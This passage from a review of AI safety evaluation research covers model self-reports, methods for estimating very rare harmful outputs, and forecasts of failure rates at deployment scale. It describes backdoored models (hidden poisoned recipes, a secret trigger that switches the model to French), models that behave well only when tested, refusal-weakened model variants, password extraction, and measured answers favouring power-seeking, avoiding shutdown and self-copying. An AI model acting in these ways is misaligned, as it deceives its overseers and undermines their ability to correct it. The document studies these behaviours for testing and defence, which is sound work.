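The best-known evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second letter of a word, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. These results suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself doesn't come only from the training examples.

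The training also improved calibration. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give the letter "a" a 70% chance of coming second. On such a task, Llama's average deviation from the true frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7, even though the training examples contained only the most likely answers, not their frequencies. The average deviation for GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers was 21.3.

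The advantage disappeared in cases closer to those that matter for safety. The models could not beat a simple baseline when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. When asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

Later work has questioned how to interpret the original result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that a model is better at predicting models similar to itself, and is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, which had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training helped, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Understanding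 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, advises caution about the idea that models have special access to their own workings.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to train self-knowledge directly by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour, using a set of questions separate from the nine evaluations. The models became much better at predicting that behaviour on new categories of question. But the training also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

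Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict features of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on these predictions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates of behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a model can work out a short answer internally while it responds, whereas no single response represents its rate of lying across many situations.

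Self-reports seem to work better when fine-tuning has given a model a distinctive behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. Models trained on trivia rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, and models trained on code at 0.36. The trivia models also chose harmful options far more often in a separate test of intentions. When the researchers trained the models to behave well again, the ratings changed. But these ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to tell how often a model will cause harm.

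*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents a method for getting a model to describe behaviour it doesn't report by default. For example, one model gave ordinary recipes, except that some of its fish recipes included poison. The method compares the model's internal activity on its training examples with its activity on neutral text. It then trains a small add-on that keeps the difference active while the model answers general questions about itself.

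The study tested models with seven hidden behaviours and one model with nothing to hide, asking each model 100 questions, five times each. On average, at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method. The share of all answers that described a made-up behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. For a model trained to switch into French after a secret code, correct reports were rare until the model had learned the behaviour, then became common. This suggests that the reports depended on more than the training data.

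To use this method, an auditor needs the training data and the ability to modify the model. The method could help the auditor decide what to test, but its output is a description such as "I tend to say things that are not true", so the auditor still has to run the model to find out how often it says untrue things.

### Estimating risks in the world

Models have done better at estimating outside risks. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts in a Delphi study with language models. Panellists in such a study give estimates, read a summary of each other's reasons and revise their answers. Engineers use these studies for quantities they can't measure directly, such as the chance that a particular cyberattack succeeds.

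Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates against known answers, using published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked five copies of a model, each playing a different expert, to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Individual estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other results was used as the estimate.

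The models relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation with the true rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one set and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. The correlation can be negative even if the models didn't have the ranking backwards, because hiding a strong agent's result lowers the average of the rest, and anyone who guesses near that average will tend to give strong agents slightly lower estimates.

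The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty. They gave a range of plausible values with each estimate, but the true rate fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents shown, so the models had to extrapolate.

The same pattern appeared in questions without known answers. Two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from a language model. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 points on average, while the two panels differed by 16.6. But in a study of melting ice sheets, the models' median estimates of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. The experts may be wrong too,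 so these comparisons measure agreement rather than accuracy.

### More capable models and the upper tail

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how well 29 models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. For each forecast, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's general capability and the accuracy of its forecasts. A negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse.

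| Quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |

Both simulations contain crashes, but more capable models did worse only when growth had been accelerating, which helps to identify the cause. Their forecasts extended the acceleration, which raised the 90th percentile but hardly moved the 10th. If growth then stopped, the upper end of the forecast was far too high.

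Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trend had broken in those cases, so the results can't show how often models would make this mistake in practice. The measles data are better evidence of that because they cover 1,339 seasons in US states before the vaccine and weren't selected for seasons in which forecasts would go wrong.

Scores that look at only one threshold missed the problem. Suppose an outbreak ends with 100 cases. Forecaster A had given an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 300, while forecaster B had given a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 10,000. For the question "will there be more than 200 cases?", A's Brier score is 0.04 and B's is 0.01, so B looks better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

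$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of at most $z$ cases, $y$ is the actual number, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A scores $0.2^2 \times 200 = 8$ and B scores $0.1^2 \times 9{,}900 = 99$, so by this measure B is about twelve times worse. Merrill and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts about a strategy game. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on long-range forecasts of the matching quantities (−0.42).

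Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them, but then followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

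In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model made bigger long-range errors on simulated epidemics than the smaller one, and the versions trained to follow instructions did worse than the originals. This suggests that both size and later training contribute to poor forecasts.

These results don't show that capable models ignore disasters. For measles, they exaggerated the bad outcome in ordinary seasons, although their higher estimates came closer to the peaks of severe ones. For house prices, the danger to a lender is a fall, so the lower end of the forecasts matters. The highest percentile the models forecast was also only the 90th, so the experiments tested outcomes with a one-in-ten chance rather than one in a million. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the comparison, and newer models may behave differently.

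### From middling rates to extremes

The cybersecurity results can't be applied to rare disasters, partly because an error of a few percentage points, which hardly matters at middling rates, can be many times the size of a tiny probability. Lorenz and Fritz's models could also compare each agent with others whose results they had seen. An unprecedented disaster has no similar cases to compare it with, so the estimate depends on extending a pattern, and small errors grow as the pattern is extended. An epidemic that grows by 6% a day instead of 5% has about 7% more daily cases after a week and, if nothing slows it down, about seven times as many after 210 days.

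Tail probabilities are just as sensitive to the assumed spread of outcomes. Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A forecaster has the right mean but uses a standard deviation of 0.8 metres:

| Highest level of the year | True chance | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.5 metres | 31% | 27% |
| Above 9 metres | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |

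The forecast for the common flood is four points too low and would look well calibrated in a small test. The forecast for the extreme flood is about 110 times too low. About 50 years of records would usually be enough to show that the standard deviation is wrong. But they would provide almost no evidence about whether the normal distribution still holds at 9 metres, and the forecast for the extreme flood depends on that assumption.

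## How accurate are methods built to estimate very rare model outputs?

On small language models, the best methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs are typically off by a factor of about five, and only after a correction based on the true probabilities. Without the correction, some estimates are a thousand times too low and others are exactly zero. On larger models, researchers have mostly checked estimates of rates above one in 10,000, so the methods' accuracy for rarer outputs is largely unknown.

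These methods run the model on chosen inputs or analyse its internal activity, then calculate a probability from the results, rather than asking the model to estimate it.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set a problem simple enough to check. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In their problem, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. For a model $M$, a target token $t$ and a stated way of generating random inputs $x$, the task is to estimate

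$$q = \Pr(M(x) = t)$$

The study used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. The researchers tested them on eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and tokens common in Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens for each combination of model and input type, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many random samples, even the most likely target would appear less than once on average.

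### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target, then use importance sampling to correct for the search. In each round, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the estimated increase and $T$ controls the strength of the change, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $T = 1$, an estimated increase of 2 multiplies a token's probability, relative to that of a token with no effect, by about 7.4.

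For each of 256 batches, the program draws inputs from the new distribution and updates the scores. The more the search has raised an input's probability, the less weight the program gives a hit on that input.

ITGIS treats each position separately, so it does poorly if the target appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can handle such combinations. It takes a long random walk from one input, replacing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose replacements and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, inputs come up in proportion to their original probability times $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the target's logit for the whole input. It then discards the early part of the walk and weights the remaining hits as before.

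### Recombining activations

A search that never finds an output can't estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible. But the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one of them is about $1/2^{256}$.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability without finding such an input. It runs the model on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one along a single direction that leads towards the target and the other containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and calculates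 the share in which the target would have the highest logit. If both parts contribute equally to the target, an event with a probability of one in 100 million takes about 10,000 inputs to detect instead of 100 million.

QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Suppose each part takes an extreme value on 1% of inputs, equally often positive and negative, and the target appears only when both are extremely positive. QLD's estimate is 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. The parts would still be uncorrelated if their extremes always occurred on the same inputs, with unrelated signs, but the true probability would be 1 in 400. They would also be uncorrelated if their extremes never occurred on the same input, and the true probability would then be zero.

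The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss for each method. A tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.40. The last column gives the typical error as a factor, calculated from the squared errors in log space.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
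| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

ITGIS was more accurate than MHIS on the one-layer model, MHIS was more accurate on the four-layer model, and the two were close on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Accuracy also varied with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that set up a pattern but 2.19 for Spanish text, where ITGIS and QLD both did better. Giving QLD many more inputs improved it only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than the two search methods, so the limit seems to come from its independence assumption.

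These scores overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates. The two searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, the staged approach described earlier for runs that come close to failure. If one case in ten passes each of six stages, $0.1^6$, or one in a million, passes all six. With 1,000 independent cases at each stage, or 6,000 in total, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain counting would need about 18.5 million cases for the same precision.

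Their method, GA-AMLS, applies this to activations. It measures progress by how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. Each stage keeps the best 40% of 2,000 sets of activations and replaces the rest with copies of those it kept, so reaching a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 stages. Between stages, the method changes each set at random. It rejects changes that take a set below the current threshold and favours activations that are typical for that kind of input.

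The estimates were less biased than QLD's, with most of them scattered around the true probabilities. The table gives the average losses on the four-layer model:

| Method | Loss with equal penalties | Loss with a higher penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 28 | 4,547 |

As on the one-layer model, QLD ranks first when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. With equal penalties, GA-AMLS and QLD were nearly tied on the two-layer model, and GA-AMLS's lead became less consistent when Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens whose true probabilities were least certain. GA-AMLS also took about seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with about a second for QLD.

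In a set of repeated runs, the standard deviation of GA-AMLS's errors across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. But the typical spread between five runs on the same token was at most about 26%, so repeating a run would usually not reveal that an estimate was badly wrong.

The worst errors seem to come from an assumption about how often activations take extreme values. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With the heavy-tailed distribution they had chosen, one of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme values rarer, 11 estimates were too low by at least that factor. GA-AMLS may also count activations that no actual text could produce.

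### Whole responses from larger models

A harmful output is usually a whole response rather than one token. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest token, an automatic judge rated its responses to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. When it chose tokens partly at random, the judge rated at least one of its 10,000 responses as harmful for 74% of the requests.

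To estimate the rates with fewer responses, they made an unsafe version of each model by changing its activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sampled responses from this version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original model is 1/5,000 as likely to write each harmful one. The estimated rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

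The two versions have to assign similar probabilities to each word. If the unsafe version gives each word of a 200-word response 10% more probability than the original does, the whole response is about 190 million times as likely under the unsafe version. Angell and colleagues therefore let the program mix the two versions, or switch to the original partway through a response, and tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests.

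For most requests, 1,000 weighted responses gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones, and across the tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, so it can't show whether the method overestimates the rarest risks. It is also imprecise at low rates. If ten of the 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

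Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in sampling in a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response). They blended the logits of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of an unsafe version in different proportions. As the original model's share rose, the rate of harmful responses fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they extended the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone. For example, if the rate is 10% when the original's share is 60% and 1% when it is 80%, the line gives 0.1% at 100%. Extending the line magnifies measurement errors. If the second rate were measured as 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.225%.

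The thirtyfold saving applies to ranking the prompts, not to estimating their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that had produced no harmful response in 100 tries. They tested how well each method separated the prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 tries from those that produced none. Their metric, AUROC, measures ranking and doesn't test calibration. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling they tested drew directly from the unsafe version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used.

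In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer outputs from a much smaller model, TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories. They estimated how often its stories are very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. It then corrects for this bias. According to the paper's conference summary, 8 million generations were enough to reach outputs with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion.

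For comparison, Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million ordinary stories, which took about the same number of tokens. These stories contained few or no examples of the rarest outputs, so they could not confirm the estimates for those outputs. The researchers instead checked how much the estimates changed when they doubled the length of each run. Some changed by nearly their full size, so the figures are probably right only to the order of magnitude. Many of the most difficult stories repeated one syllable dozens of times without a space, which the formula treats as a very long word.

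### Three methods on the same model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared several methods directly in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their own method is a form of splitting. The model writes many responses at once, and the program pauses them at intervals and groups them by the model's internal state. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

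They compared it with the method of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which learns to steer the model towards the event. Each method got 1,024 responses per run from Llama-3.1-8B, and the measured rates came from 10,000 ordinary responses. The estimates are averages over five runs:

| Harmful content | Measured rate | Twisted SMC | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble |
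|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

All three methods underestimated the rates of the two more common kinds of harm. For the rarest kind, Angell and colleagues' method gave more than twice the measured rate, and twisted SMC gave zero.

Rates of 2% to 4% hardly need special methods. Counting the harmful responses in five ordinary samples of 1,024 responses each would have estimated the disinformation rate with a relative standard error of about 9%, whereas the weighted ensemble's average estimate was 14% too low. In the same test, only 2.3% of the responses sampled by the method of Angell and colleagues were harmful, slightly less than the original model's rate. The steering evidently had little effect, so the test may not show how well the method performs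 when the steering works.

Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, toxic stories from the small model TinyStories-33M. One prompt led to a toxic story about once in 81,000 tries. The average estimate exceeded this measured rate by 10% for twisted SMC, 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues, and 4% for one version of the weighted ensemble. But the measured rate came from only about 13 toxic stories, so its relative standard error is 28%, too large to tell which average was closest to the true rate.

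Single runs of 14,336 stories were much less accurate. The spread of the estimates was 1.6 times the true rate for the weighted ensemble, 3.0 times for the method of Angell and colleagues, and 3.5 times for twisted SMC. Plain counting would have a spread of 2.4 times the true rate, but it would estimate zero in 84% of runs, compared with 3% to 13% for the other three methods.

### When zero looks precise

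All five runs of twisted SMC estimated zero for illegal goods, so the spread was also zero. A tester could easily mistake this for strong evidence of safety. The usual standard error for importance sampling would also be zero, because the program calculates it from the failures it finds.

Counting failures among ordinary responses gives some protection against this mistake. If 1,024 responses include no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.29% on the failure rate, which is above the measured rate of 0.25%. The rule doesn't apply to a search, because the search may never reach the responses that fail.

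Even if a search finds some failures, it can miss another kind and give an estimate that is too low but has a small standard error, as in the example of the robot and the cat.

Liu and colleagues produced a similar error by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They first estimated how often stories exceeded a strict toxicity threshold, and all the methods came fairly close. They then reused the same stories with a looser threshold, which the model exceeds nearly seven times as often. Estimates from twisted SMC and the method of Angell and colleagues were now about 60% too low, because both methods had concentrated their sampling on the most toxic stories. The best versions of the weighted ensemble, which always samples from the original model, gave estimates within about 2%.

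A method can be correct on average and still return zero on most runs. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial stories at random instead of by the model's internal state, the average estimate was less than twice the measured rate, but 91% of the runs returned zero.

### Which inputs the probability assumes

All of these probabilities depend on an assumed source of inputs. Wu and Hilton's figures apply to strings of independent tokens, whereas the words in real messages depend on each other. The studies of whole responses estimate a separate rate for each prompt, so their figures don't account for the different ways people ask for things.

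That variety can matter more than the method's error. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless rewordings of each request, with nearly the same meaning. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful responses rose from about one in 7 million for the original wording to one in 700 for the worst rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request rose from zero to 14%. If one user in 10,000 chose that rewording and every other wording was safe, the rate over all users would be about one in 70,000, and it would be ten times as high if ten users in 10,000 chose it.

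Wu and Hilton suggest testing for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test by using a different input distribution, one broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive after release. The resulting estimate wouldn't predict how often the model fails in use, but it could show whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident.

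## Can failure rates at deployment scale be forecast from small tests?

Forecasts from small tests can be useful, but they become less reliable as failures get rarer. OpenAI replayed old conversations to forecast how often its new models would misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour common enough to count in the replays, the median error was a factor of 1.5. Researchers at Anthropic tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but some were off by a factor of thousands. Neither method can forecast a kind of failure that nothing in the test triggers.

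The simplest forecast multiplies the failure rate in the test by the number of queries expected after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation and shows that the result depends on what counts as a failure. For example, the ratio between two models' expected failures changed when the definition included gibberish. If no failures occur in the test, the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size.

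### Extending a straight line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the forecast of zero by giving each query its own failure probability, $p$, which can be above zero even if the query got a safe response in the test. The paper measures $p$ either by using the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer or by sampling many responses to the query. It then studies how the highest $p$ in a set of queries grows as the set gets larger.

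To do this, they convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.63, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast cannot exceed 100%.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random draws behaves. For a wide range of distributions, the largest draw follows one of three patterns as the number of draws grows. The pattern depends on whether the tail has an upper limit, thins out roughly exponentially or thins out more slowly. Jones and colleagues assume the exponential case, known as the Gumbel pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

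$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

which is a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.

They expect this pattern by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training continues, and searching more and more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

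To forecast from 1,000 test queries, the method takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the fraction of queries that scored at least that high. The highest score is paired with 1/1,000, the next with 2/1,000, and so on. The method then fits a line through these ten points and extends it to the fraction that matches the deployment, such as 1/100,000 for 100,000 queries.

Suppose the fitted slope is −2 and the intercept is −12. For 100,000 queries, $\ln(1/100{,}000)$ is −11.5, so the line gives a score of −0.24, which converts to a probability of 28%. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

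| Number of queries | Failure probability of the one-in-that-many query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000003 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 28% |
| 1 million | 67% |

The worst of 100,000 queries exceeds the one-in-100,000 mark about 63% of the time, so 28% is not an upper limit.

An ordinary test would probably miss this danger. If the line is right, 1,000 queries answered once each have about a 1% chance of producing any failure, while 100,000 queries have a 71% chance. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope, which depends on only ten queries. A slope of −2.5 through the same one-in-1,000 point would lower the forecast from 28% to 13%.

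### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000.

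They compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. They also forecast the share of queries with a failure probability above a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

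| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

For the highest failure probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86% within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

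The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. It also benefited more from additional data. Its average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000.

The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test that is closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information, however the model worded it. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest at deployment gave an error of about a factor of 3. When a query with a failure probability above 50% appeared only at deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

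Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), such as one that made it a legal adviser, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no prompt in the test had made a misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

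These experiments all drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that users may use it in new ways. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they had no data at that scale to test this.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their set of reworded harmful requests. They estimated the failure probability for 30% of the 7,725 wordings and used extreme value theory to predict the highest failure probability among the remaining 70%. The forecasts were reliable at various thresholds, but this test was easier because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the wordings at random, so nearly every request in one set had a close variant in the other.

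### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out what causes the errors of the Gumbel method. If $\hat{Q}$ is the forecast of the highest score and $Y$ is the highest score that occurs, then

$$\hat{Q} - Y = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

$T$ is the error from fitting a line to only a few points, $C$ is the error from a curved tail, and $G$ is the error from a type of failure that the test missed.

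$T$ usually makes the forecast too high. The ten highest scores in a test depend partly on luck, and their scatter tends to make the fitted line too flat, so it reaches the one-in-100,000 level at too high a score. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is too high, on average, by as much as if the deployment were 4.6 times larger. This factor is 2.2 for a deployment ten times the size of the test and 9.6 for one a thousand times the size. In the worked example with slope −2, the average forecast score corresponds to a failure probability of 64%, while the average score of the worst query corresponds to 38%.

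$C$ can work in either direction. The forecast is too high if extreme scores are rarer than a straight line implies and too low if they are more common.

$G$ always pushes the forecast below the true rate. In the earlier robot example, a cat is in the robot's path on one trip in 1,000 and makes a drop far more likely. A test of 100 trips has a 90% chance of including no cat, in which case the fitted line reflects only the risk without cats. A deployment of 10,000 trips will include about ten trips with a cat. The other errors may partly cancel $G$, but the ten highest scores from trips without a cat contain no information about it.

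Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these errors in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They gave each conversation several scores and used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The table gives the average error, divided by the amount the highest score rises when the number of conversations grows 2.7-fold. $T$ alone would produce an average error of +0.79 in each row.

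| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity rating | +2.46 |
| Length of the response | +1.85 |
| Average improbability of each word | +0.83 |
| Log-probability of starting with an offensive word | +0.35 |
| Total improbability of the response | −0.66 |

Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think some scores approach an upper limit that the smaller sample doesn't reach, so the fitted line continues past that limit. Increasing the sample from 1,000 conversations to 25,000 didn't fix this, and the error moved towards +0.79 only for the average improbability of each word. Fitting the line to 500 points instead of ten made the forecast for length too low and the one for average improbability much too high.

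These scores mostly measure properties of text rather than the chance of a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the last three in the table from the word probabilities of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so those three would differ for other models. The scores still show that a developer can't assume the errors found with one score will apply to another.

### Training a model to fail predictably

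The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model to make its tail easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, used the test set to make a forecast for the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Training can make a model both more predictable and more dangerous. In one demonstration, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance that the worst prompt would extract the password was 35%, but the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was accurate because more prompts could extract the password, and both figures were about 98%.

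For their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any part of an update that would raise the risk on a task. When the forecast is too low, the model can then reduce the error only by making the dangerous tasks safer.

The main language experiment again used the password game, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but about 0.3% ended in strings that a search program had optimized to extract it. Each test set had 44 prompts and usually included none of these, while each deployment set had 891 prompts and included about three. On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8. The chance that the worst prompt would extract the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

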